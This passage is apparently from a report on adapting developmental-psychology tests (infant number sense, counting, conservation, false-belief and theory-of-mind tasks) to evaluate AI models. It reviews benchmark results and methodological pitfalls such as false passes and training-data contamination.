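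Wynn's result has held up better than her conclusion. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, pooled 26 samples with 550 infants and found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations. They thought there was probably some publication bias, but that the effect would remain above zero. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) is more sceptical, because Wynn's first two experiments only just reached statistical significance and selective publication inflates pooled averages.

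Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with an eye tracker in *Young infants' visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks*. Of 34 infants, 31 looked longer at the impossible ending. When a subtraction wrongly left two toys, 15 of 17 infants looked longer at the toy that should have gone than at the other. If they had been checking the total, both toys should have held their attention. The finding suggests that infants keep track of individual objects and notice when one is out of place, which requires no arithmetic. Infants may also respond to the amount of stuff. In an experiment described in Science News' *Numbers in Mind*, six-month-olds showed little interest when two small Lego toys turned into one toy of the same total area, but looked longer at two toys that were too big.

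The different endings in Wynn's experiment would make good matched versions of a video for testing a video model's surprise score, with object size varied as a further control. An assessor should label the row for this test "tracks up to three hidden objects", because a pass would not be evidence that the model can add.

### Comparing large quantities

Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, used sets too large to track object by object. They showed each of 16 infants a series of arrays, all with 8 dots or all with 16, until the infant lost interest, and then alternated between the two numbers. In the first phase, the 8-dot and 16-dot arrays had the same average total area, brightness and outline length. In the test phase, they had the same dot size and spacing. An infant responding to area or crowding therefore had no reason to prefer the new number,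 but 12 of the 16 looked longer at it. Another 16 infants, tested with 8 and 12 dots, showed no preference.

Infants in other studies distinguished 2 from 3, the same ratio as 8 to 12. Xu and Spelke suggest that infants treat a small set as separate objects and a large set as a collection with an approximate size.

Adults who cannot count the items also depend on the ratio. The standard model represents each number *n* as a bell curve centred on *n*, with a spread of *w* times *n*. The person errs when the two noisy values come out in the wrong order. In the form that *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'* (2019) fitted to neural networks, rearranged to give errors, the rule is

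error = ½ erfc( |n₁ − n₂| / (√2 · w · √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

Here erfc is the complementary error function, which measures the tail of a bell curve, and *w* is the person's Weber fraction. A smaller *w* means sharper discrimination. To work out 12 against 16 for someone with *w* = 0.15:

1. The difference between the numbers is 4.
2. The combined spread is 0.15 × √(144 + 256) = 3.
3. The difference is therefore 1.33 spreads, and about 9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

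For 8 against 16, the difference is 8 and the combined spread is 2.68, which makes 2.98 spreads and an error of about 0.1%.

| Comparison | Ratio | Predicted error, *w* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | 1:2 | 0.1% |
| 80 and 160 | 1:2 | 0.1% |
| 12 and 16 | 3:4 | 9% |
| 120 and 160 | 3:4 | 9% |
| 15 and 16 | 15:16 | 38% |

Some researchers use "Weber fraction" to mean the ratio at which a person is right 75% of the time. *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models* (2018) gives the usual human ratio as 1.14, or 7:8, which corresponds to a *w* of about 0.14 in this formula.

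The rule helps to show how a model gets its answers. A system that counts each item exactly should compare 15 with 16 as accurately as 8 with 16. If it sometimes miscounts, its errors will depend on the number of items as well as the ratio. A system that compares noisy estimates should do equally well on 12 versus 16 and 120 versus 160, but badly on 15 versus 16. A test therefore needs pairs with the same ratio at several sizes, and some pairs of close numbers. High scores on the close pairs suggest counting only if the model cannot infer the answer from total area or density.

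A ratio effect alone is weak evidence, because the whole accuracy curve has to fit the formula above. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a Llama language model's accuracy at comparing numbers rose from 75.2% when the larger was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times the smaller. The paper puts the Weber fraction at about 0.20, but a *w* of 0.20 predicts about 57% and almost 100% at those ratios. The real curve is much flatter, so noisy comparison can't be the whole explanation. A Mistral model in the same study scored exactly 50% at picking the larger of two numerals because it was responding to the position of the options, so its score measured an answering bias rather than a sense of quantity.

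Fewer studies test approximate quantity in pictures. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared people's and models' estimates of what proportion of the squares in an image were black. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 gave estimates about 10 points higher than people's. The reasoning models o4-mini and GLM-4.6V were closer, with estimates about 2.5 points lower than people's.

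### What a count is for

Many children can recite the numbers to ten before they can hand over three toys on request. The Give-N task tests whether they know what the number words mean. In the version that *Early number word learning* describes, the experimenter asks a child to give a puppet one toy car. The number requested then goes up by one after each success and down by one after each failure. A child who gives three correctly at least two times out of three, but cannot do the same with four, is a "three-knower". A child who can give five is classed as a "cardinal-principle knower", who understands that the last word of a count gives the size of the set. According to *Nothing from Something* (2026), five is informative because children often learn the first four numbers one at a time, and after that can generalise to larger ones.

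Give-N requires a child to produce a set. Recognising that a picture shows three things is a different task, and *Recognition of small numbers in subset knowers* points out that the relationship between the two is less well understood. Most AI counting tests ask only for recognition, so a high score on them is not equivalent to passing Give-N.

### How vision-language models count

The most informative recent test is *Give the Model a Finger*, from October 2026, in which Jia and colleagues gave nine models 682 images of dots and everyday objects. In one condition the model simply stated a number. In another it chose coordinates, and a program drew a numbered tag at each one and returned the picture. The program could not recognise anything, so the model still had to find the objects itself. Some of the results were:

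| Model | Largest number of dots counted exactly at least 80% of the time | Exact counts in photographs of 8–80 objects | Final answer equals number of tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 52% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 51% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 24% | 51% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12% | 65% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 14% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 22% | 93% |

The first two columns of scores come from direct answers and the last from tagging. Some of the ranges are imprecise. Claude Sonnet 5's, for example, could be anywhere from 6 to 50. Models with a reasoning effort setting ran at low effort. The study included no people, so the scores cannot be compared with a child's.

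The last column resembles a test of the cardinal principle, because a child who understands counting should give the last number used as the total. But a mismatch between a model's answer and its tag count is ambiguous, because the models could not delete tags. When their answers differed from the tag count, the answers were closer to the true number in 83% of cases. If a model answers differently because it has detected errors in its tags, its problem is with pointing, and it may still understand totals.

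Jia and colleagues also tested whether the tags affected the answer. After the model's first round of tagging, they secretly removed one correct tag. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the missing object again in 84% of runs, and GPT-5 mini in 33%. They also asked three models to tag the same arrays in opposite orders, which should not change the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash's totals matched about as often as when it repeated the same order. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, gave matching totals on 44% of arrays when the order was reversed and 65% when it was repeated.

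Even the strongest models sometimes estimate instead of counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote out its reasoning for 30 images with 80 or more dots. In 6 cases it tallied row by row, and every total was exact. In the other 24 it divided the image into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates, which gave the exact number only 8 times. A single accuracy score would combine counting and estimating, which are different abilities.

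The size of the objects can also reveal the answer. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked seven open models to choose among twelve possible counts for 10,800 artificial images. Accuracy ranged from 15.6% for a small 2025 model to 84.0% for Qwen3VL-8B. One condition kept the total area of the objects constant, and the models improved. That rules out simple dependence on total area, but each object had to shrink as the number rose, so the models may have used object size as a clue. Xu and Spelke's design is stronger because the cues that varied in one phase were constant in the other.

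### Looking inside the models

A model may miscount the objects in an image because its vision is poor or because it fails to turn a good internal estimate into words. Fu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the number of objects from a model's internal activity. The probes could read the number early in the part of the model that processes images, and differences in final accuracy were mainly associated with the language part. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity can match the correct count better than its answer does.

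These results suggest that models can have more competence at counting than their performance shows, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. It can also detect something other than number. Fu and colleagues trained their probes on dots of one fixed size, so the total coloured area rose with the number of dots, and the probes could have been detecting area. *Counting Circuits* (2026) criticises earlier probing studies for relying on overly simple images, and uses activation patching instead. In this method, researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied activity affects the answer, which a probe alone cannot establish.

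### Conservation

In Piaget's test, a child agrees that two matching rows of tokens are equal, the experimenter spreads one row out, and the child judges again. Children who do not yet conserve number say the longer row has more. Asking the same question twice may itself suggest that the answer has changed. ShortCutsTV (2011), a set of teaching notes, summarises a 1974 experiment in which Susan Rose and Marion Blank asked only the second question, and six-year-olds were more often right. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* recounts an experiment in which James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson asked both questions but had a "naughty teddy bear" disturb the row. More children then said that the number was unchanged, so the usual test had underestimated their competence.

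The right answer to a classic conservation question is always "the same", so a model can pass by giving that answer every time. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. They filmed 192 transformations that conserved number, length, size or volume, and 192 matched ones in which the quantity changed, then gave 112 models frames from the videos and three possible answers. Six people averaged 98% correct, while the models ranged from about 20% to 69%. Models that did better when the quantity was conserved tended to do worse when it changed.

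The fairest score counts a pair only if the model gets both versions right. Random guessing would get one pair in nine right, or 11%, and always answering "the same" would score zero. Of the 112 models, 82 scored below 10%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, got more than a third of the pairs right. When the researchers replaced the frames with blank white images, models still answered "the same" roughly 70% to 86% of the time, depending on the kind of trial.

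Luo and colleagues also reworded the questions, the equivalent of asking a child more naturally. Describing the change as a continuous process helped slightly with number and length, but defining conservation in the question did not remove the bias. Most of these models tend to say that the number has not changed when it has, which is the opposite of the error young children make.

### Counting and advanced mathematics

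GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score was near-perfect, but its counting score in *HumanSightBench* was low, as was every other system's. Neither *HumanSightBench* nor *PhysCount*, which uses mirrors and glass, tests counting of plain dots. Jia and colleagues did not include GPT-6 Astra, so the number of items it can count in simple arrays is unknown. That number may well be large, since Gemini 3.7 Flash can count up to 150.

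The contrast still shows that a mathematics score cannot substitute for a counting score. A written problem gives quantities as symbols, whereas a crowded photograph requires the solver to separate the objects and remember which ones it has counted. Children have an approximate sense of number years before they learn formal mathematics, and psychologists have asked whether the first makes the second possible. These models show that a machine can do research-level mathematics without reliably counting objects in pictures. A model that miscounts apples in a photograph may understand the whole numbers very well, so the profile should record the failure under visual counting rather than "number".

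### When a model counts by writing code

A model that can run programs may count the dots in a picture with a few lines of code. If the model finds each dot itself and uses the program only to keep the tally, it can count, just as a person who keeps a tally with pencil marks can. If the program finds the dots, the model has shown that it can choose and write a suitable program, which is a useful ability but a different one from counting.

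Jia and colleagues' tags, which worked like pencil marks, seldom helped. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, only one of the nine models improved reliably, from 65.6% to 78.9%. On dots, GPT-5 mini lost 30 points because it placed its tags badly. Another routine used a script to cut each picture into tiles and combine the counts. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this routine worked very well on sparse dots but gave the exact number in only 3% of the crowded photographs, so a program that succeeds on clean test images may not work on real ones. The errors arose partly because the routine counted objects on tile borders twice.

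A test for someone who wants to count stock on shelves should allow code and use photographs of those shelves, because only the accuracy of the whole system matters. To test what a network has learned from images, or to compare it with children, the assessor should switch off any software that finds the objects. The difference between counting with and without software also matters when counting is an unstated step in a larger task, such as opening the third drawer from the left, because a model may not write a program for that step or may not have time to run one.

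With code switched off, a model can still reason at length about a picture instead of answering from a single glance. Even when told to reply with only a number, Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning per answer, and 3,146 for 150 dots. A profile should list counting with and without code in separate rows, and state the reasoning setting for both.

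## Testing understanding of other people's goals and beliefs

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people want, know and believe. Most tests of it consist of a story and a question. That makes them easy to give to a language model, but the stories may have been in its training data.

### The false-belief task

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the best-known test with a story about a boy called Maxi:

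1. Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out.
2. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard.
3. Maxi comes back for his chocolate, and the child says where he will look.

The right answer is the blue cupboard. Children have to set aside what they know and answer based on what Maxi wrongly believes. None of the three-year-olds in the original study did this consistently, but 57% of children aged four to six did, as did 86% of those aged six to nine. In a common variant, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child says what the character thinks is inside.

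Maxi's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could pass by saying where the chocolate really is. But a test-taker could also pass by always naming the first cupboard. A good test therefore includes matched stories in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, so his belief is true and the correct answer is the second cupboard.

### The Wellman and Liu scale

Children learn several things about other minds, including that people can hold false beliefs. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu arranged five tasks of similar format in the order preschool children usually pass them.

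| Task | What the child has to understand |
|---|---|
| Differing desires | Another person may want something that the child does not |
| Differing beliefs | Another person may hold a different belief, when the child doesn't know who is right |
| Access to knowledge | Someone who has not looked inside a box does not know what it contains |
| False belief | Someone may believe what the child knows to be wrong |
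| Hidden emotion | Someone may feel one thing and show another |

A child who passes a later task has usually passed the earlier ones too. An assessor can check whether a model shows the same order.

### Which infant findings are safe to use

Amanda Woodward tested a simpler ability in 1998, understanding that people reach for things because they want them. Infants watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys until they lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions, so that the hand either took a new path to the same toy or the old path to the other toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, which suggests that they had paid more attention to the goal than to the movement. They did not show this difference when an inanimate object of about the same size touched the toy instead. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker effect.

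Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review later studies of infants' reasoning about goals, knowledge and false beliefs, and the controversy over them. It would be surprising if infants could reason about false beliefs, because children fail Maxi's story until about age four. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together, has since tested two findings about infants' social understanding in large replications.

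*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a ManyBabies project, repeated a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a character struggle up a hill while another character pushed it up or down. Nearly all the infants in the original study then reached for the helper. In the new study, 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants, of whom 567 met the criteria for analysis. Among those who saw the original scenes, 49.34% chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance. Infants may lack the preference, have a weaker one than psychologists had thought, or develop it later.

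The other project studied anticipatory looks, meaning where a child looks just before somebody acts. Some earlier studies had reported that toddlers' looks anticipate what a person with a false belief will do, but several laboratories failed to repeat this, in some cases even with adults. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier distinction, between a person who knows something and one who does not. The 703 adults looked differently in the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. The researchers could not tell whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the method failed to reveal it. They did not test false belief, so the earlier claims remain unconfirmed but not refuted.

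An assessor should therefore not treat it as established that infants prefer helpers or that their looks anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. The spoken false-belief task is a safer basis for comparison. Woodward's design is worth borrowing, but an assessor should not use it as a source of scores.

### Video tests of goals

Two benchmarks from 2021 adapt experiments on how infants understand goals to test models that process video. One of them, AGENT, tests four things, including whether a model expects agents to act efficiently. It also checks whether what the model learns transfers to new scenes. For example, a model might learn from scenes where an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, then be tested on a scene where the agent can go through a hole in a barrier.

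The Baby Intuitions Benchmark uses animations of simple shapes and compares a model's surprise at expected and unexpected actions. When Gala Stojnić and colleagues gave it to 11-month-olds and neural networks in 2023, the networks' expectations did not match the infants'. Those networks are now old. Researchers can rarely measure surprise in commercial models, so most of the evidence about recent models comes from tests that use written stories.

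### The dispute over language models, 2023 to 2025

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski started the argument over whether language models have theory of mind. To keep models from answering from memory, he had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about the same share as six-year-olds solved in earlier studies. The version of his paper published in 2024 counted a task as solved only if the model also got its true-belief and reversed variants right. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks had never measured it.

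Tomer Ullman replied, also in 2023, by altering small details of such stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, still answered that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag.

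In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did worse at spotting faux pas, apparently because it tended not to commit to an interpretation. Strachan and colleagues also gave people the altered stories. People did worse on these than on the originals, but still scored well above the models.

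Ullman later co-wrote a review of the debate, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which argues that the two sides were often answering different questions. Researchers who credited models with theory of mind mostly meant that the models gave the same answers as people, while those who denied it mostly meant that the models did not reach their answers in the same way. The review illustrates the difference with the mirror test, which an animal or child passes by touching a mark on its own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot would pass without recognising itself, but its success would not discredit the test for children.

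Hu and colleagues also concede that altered stories are harder in ways that have nothing to do with beliefs. The transparent bag requires some physical reasoning. A written story can also mislead by including details that nobody would notice in real life. A reader told that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag may infer that Sam must rely on the label. They therefore recommend measuring how people do on the same items instead of assuming that people would get them all right.

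Nobody should quote GPT-4's 75% or GPT-3.5's mistake about the bag as a description of current systems.

### How newer models do on altered stories

Ullman's stories may have entered the training data of later models, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new ones on the same principles. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all with reasoning switched on. The models passed most of the alterations, such as one in which a friend tells the character to ignore a misleading label. All four failed two kinds of story in which a character could see the object.

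In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves the room. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

That mistake is revealing, but the item is also poor, because the story ends by saying that Adu does not know what happened while he was away. Many readers might take this as a hint to answer "the chest". De Haan and colleagues did not test any people, so their results do not show whether the models did worse than people would.

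Their paper also reprints more informative results from a 2025 study that used matched true-belief questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Correct on false beliefs | Correct on true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% |
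| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini got almost every false-belief story right but most true-belief stories wrong. Its average stayed at about 64% throughout, so the average doesn't show this change. On a test made up only of false-belief stories, the model would have looked nearly perfect. With more reasoning, o1 instead kept its high score on false-belief stories and improved somewhat on true-belief ones.

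The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* gives results for several 2026 models on FANToM, a test built from conversations that people join and leave. The model has to work out who knows what and answer several differently worded questions about the same information. On the strict score, it gets credit for a set of questions only if it answers all of them correctly.

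GPT-4 had the best strict score in 2023, at 12.3. In the rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. People scored 87.5 in the original study. The comparison is approximate because the rerun used a fifth of the question sets and had another AI model grade the answers.

The models did better when they chose between two stated beliefs than when they had to list everyone who knew something. Some errors were failures to track who knew what. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, said a man knew a story that someone had told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 tended to leave people off its lists unless they had explicitly shown that they knew, which resembles GPT-4's earlier reluctance on faux pas questions. A few questions were flawed. In one conversation, a speaker greets a newcomer by the name of someone who had been there earlier. The model reasonably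 inferred that the speaker had confused the two and would expect the newcomer to know what he had said, but the answer key marked this wrong.

GPT-6 Astra appears in none of these comparisons.

People can score surprisingly low when a familiar test story changes. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people read about a violin that someone moves from one of four containers to another. Only 59% to 71% of them, depending on the condition, chose the original container. GPT-5 predicted that 80% to 85% would. Between 46% and 62% of its written reasoning cited research findings, which mostly come from simpler tasks with two containers. Its training data evidently included such findings, and relying on them led it to overestimate human scores.

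### CogToM and the "developmental inversion"

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (January 2026) adapted a much wider range of psychologists' tests. Their benchmark has 46 tasks and 8,513 items in Chinese and English, each a short scene with multiple-choice questions. They tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Average accuracy rose from about 50% for the Llama 2 models to over 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max.

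Tong and colleagues then arranged some of the tasks by the age at which children master them. The earliest was the "yummy-yucky" task, which tests whether a model understands that someone may like a food that others find disgusting. The last was about hidden emotions. Many of the models did better on the late tasks than on the early ones, a pattern the researchers call "developmental inversion". Qwen-7B-Chat, from 2023, scored 5% on the yummy-yucky task and 71% on hidden emotions.

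The inversion is smaller in newer models. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but 62% on the See-Know task, which tests understanding of the link between seeing something and knowing about it. GPT-5.1 was weak in one early ability, whereas Qwen-7B-Chat's scores rose along almost the whole sequence.

Several features of the benchmark make it hard to compare with child development:

- No children took it. The ages come from the original experiments, in which toddlers might show what they understood by handing someone a snack. Choosing among four written options is a different task.
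- Wellman and Liu gave their tasks a similar format, so that differences in difficulty would reflect the ideas involved. The tasks in *CogToM* come from many different experiments, and some may be harder for reasons unrelated to other minds.
- The models had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.
- GPT-5.1 generated most of the items along with draft answers, which human annotators then checked. It is odd that it did so badly on See-Know items that it had helped to write. Writing a question is easier than answering one, but the single-letter format may also have hidden some of its ability.

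*CogToM* found the clearest weakness in questions about what other people can perceive from where they are. Median accuracy across models on these questions was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the models must have been making consistent errors. The annotators agreed on every item in this category, so ambiguous questions are an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o's failure at perspective-taking with pictures fits this pattern.

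### How belief reasoning develops during training

Researchers can also borrow from developmental psychology by following one model as it learns. Some developers of open models publish copies saved at intervals during training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used such copies of the Olmo2 and Pythia models. They asked whether a model learns to track the facts of a story before it learns to track what the characters believe.

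In one of their 192 passages, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage breaks off with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible endings:

log-odds = log₂( p(start location) / p(end location) )

If the model gave "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.15, the log-odds would be 1. A positive value is correct if David was out when Marta moved the wine, and incorrect if he watched her move it. This method needs no instructions or answer format, so it avoids some of the auxiliary demands of a questionnaire.

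Only the two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, scored above chance on false-belief passages during the main stage of training. They did so late, after training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, and only when the last sentence contained "thinks". They scored below chance when the last sentence described David going to get the wine, although later fine-tuning improved the 13-billion-parameter model's score on these passages. The word "thinks" also shifted that model's answers towards the old location when David had seen the wine being moved, so its answers depended partly on the verb and not only on what David had seen.

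Tracking the situation did generally come first. The 13-billion-parameter model learned where the object started and ended up before it learned to track beliefs, and it was more accurate about the locations. But while it could identify who had moved the wine to the fridge, it could not identify who had put it in the garage. When the sentence began "Marta thinks", it tended to choose the old location, even though Marta had moved the wine herself. A person could hardly work out that David is mistaken without knowing who did what.

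*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) also followed Olmo2 through training and found that it learned grammar much earlier than false-belief reasoning. These results may not apply to much larger commercial models, but Olmo2 was a reasonable choice because its 13-billion-parameter version was among the best of the 41 open models that Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*.

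### Acting on what others believe

A model that can report what someone else believes may still fail to use that information. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated home, where AI agents have different information and can send each other only a few messages. For example, an agent may have to put a bowl on a table and make sure that a partner in another room knows it is there. The researchers discarded any task that agents could not complete when they were told everything. Failures on the remaining tasks should therefore reflect trouble keeping track of who knows what, rather than trouble moving around the house.

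On the harder set, none of the seven models, which included GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts, but they averaged 45% on direct questions about what their partners knew. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report beliefs but not reliably act on them. However, the researchers had generated the harder tasks mainly from examples that such models had already failed, so very low scores were to be expected. Gemini Flash showed the opposite pattern on the standard set, where it completed the task in 42.5% of attempts but scored only 27.5% on the questions.

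Models look more capable when tested with games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that tried to outguess them to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to each program and did better than people. The researchers had replaced the names of the three moves with arbitrary letters, so the model could not rely on habits associated with the words. The comparison was not quite fair, because people had three seconds for each move while the models received a written record of earlier rounds.

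In a second game, GPT-4.1 did far worse than people until the researchers told it to predict its opponent's choice before making its own. It then did about as well as people. Better predictions cannot fully explain the improvement, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more when it had to predict, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

### Pattern matching or an unreliable ability?

Tong and colleagues think that models simulate theory of mind by matching patterns in text. De Haan and colleagues argue that models already have much of this ability, although odd wording easily disrupts it. They also argue that training models to reason makes them more reliable.

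There is good evidence of pattern matching in some models. Olmo2 responded to the word "thinks" in stories where it should have made no difference. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, 2026) reports that GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Claude made its mistake about the flower just after identifying the story as a famous test.

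Other mistakes look more like lapses. In one test, a man put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that he would believe the box held shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. There is also some evidence from inside models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which probes on two small models could read a character's belief separately from the true state of the world. As with counting, a probe may find information that the model does not use.

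The two readings predict different effects of longer reasoning. If a model merely recognises the false-belief test, it should give the standard answer more often, and so do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as o3-mini did. A model with an unreliable ability should make fewer errors of both kinds. The results for o1 are closer to this second pattern, although it still got about half of the true beliefs wrong.

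Pattern matching explains much of the evidence on GPT-4o and earlier models. It explains less of the evidence on GPT-5, since remembered stories would help little in adapting to an opponent in a game with meaningless letters. GPT-5 probably has a usable ability to understand others' goals and beliefs but applies it unreliably, whether or not the ability works as it does in people. Running matched true- and false-belief stories at several reasoning settings would test this directly in a newer model.

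## Ruling out false passes and false failures

A false pass is a correct result from a system that lacks the ability being tested, and a false failure is a wrong result from a system that has it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) contrasts two language failures. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the verb, so the slip is a failure of performance, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the competence.

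### How psychologists learned to distrust both results

Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards, tapping a hoof to give his answers. Some people suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could perform with the trainer away, and in 1904 an official study found his abilities genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression, which Pfungst himself made even when he tried not to. Testing Hans without his trainer hadn't ruled out these cues from other questioners.

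Melanie Mitchell used this case in her 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, and in its written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She also describes a dispute over the 2007 finding that infants prefer helpers. In 2012, a group led by D. Scarf noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push but never bounced in the hinderer's scene. When the group moved the bounce to the hinderer's scene, infants chose the hinderer, which suggested that the original result was a false pass. J. K. Hamlin, who had led the 2007 study, replied that infants might not have recognised the climber's goal in Scarf's scenes, which would make the new result a false failure. The ManyBabies replication later found no preference for either character.

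Children also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the ability being tested. They may misunderstand the question, as some did when experimenters asked the same conservation question twice. The task may also require them to remember too much or hold back a tempting answer. Firestone points out that poor motor control would make babies drop their favourite toys even if they knew about gravity.

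### Firestone's case for like constraints

Firestone argues that psychologists already make such allowances for infants and chimpanzees, and that researchers should make them for machines too. He proposes three ways to do this, each based on an experiment with image-recognition networks.

| Method | Apparent difference | Result under fairer conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the machine as people are limited | Changes too small for people to notice make a network call a cat a dog | When networks viewed pictures through a simulated retina, the changes that fooled them also made people see a dog at a brief glance |
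| Limit people as the machine is limited | Networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" | People who had to choose from the networks' labels agreed with them more often than chance |
| Give each a suitable version of the task | As a patch of a picture shrinks, people's recognition collapses suddenly and networks' declines gradually | The patches had come from experiments on people. With patches chosen for networks, their accuracy also collapsed suddenly |

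These networks are old, and better-than-chance agreement doesn't rule out real differences. But the rules still apply to current comparisons. For instance, a fairer version of the rock-paper-scissors study would give people more time and the same written record GPT-5 had.

### Mitchell's recommendations

Mitchell makes six recommendations, drawn from research on babies and animals:

- Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in babies, animals and machines.
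- Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design a control for each other strategy that could produce the same behaviour.
- Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust.
- Find out how the system gets its answers.
- Ask whether some unrelated part of the task is hiding the ability.
- Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

She thinks the second may be the most important.

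Her own group found both false passes and false failures in one test, ConceptARC, which uses puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside. The solver sees how some coloured grids change and applies the same rule to a new grid. The group gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models, with numbers standing for the colours, and asked them to state the rule too. When a model's grid was correct, its rule was the intended one only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules relied on the numbers, which people never saw. When the models received pictures instead, they did badly, but sometimes they stated the right rule and then misjudged the size of the grid, which would look like a failure of abstract reasoning if only accuracy were scored.

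### Items in the training data

In The Yale Review, Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training stopped in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Comparing results on older and newer items is a good check for false passes, as long as the two sets are equally hard.

Researchers can also check whether a model can recite the test. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of 30 well-known riddles and asked them to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and those that recited more also solved more. But a model that can't recite an item may still have learned from similar ones, so new, private items are safer.

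### Answers that don't need the image

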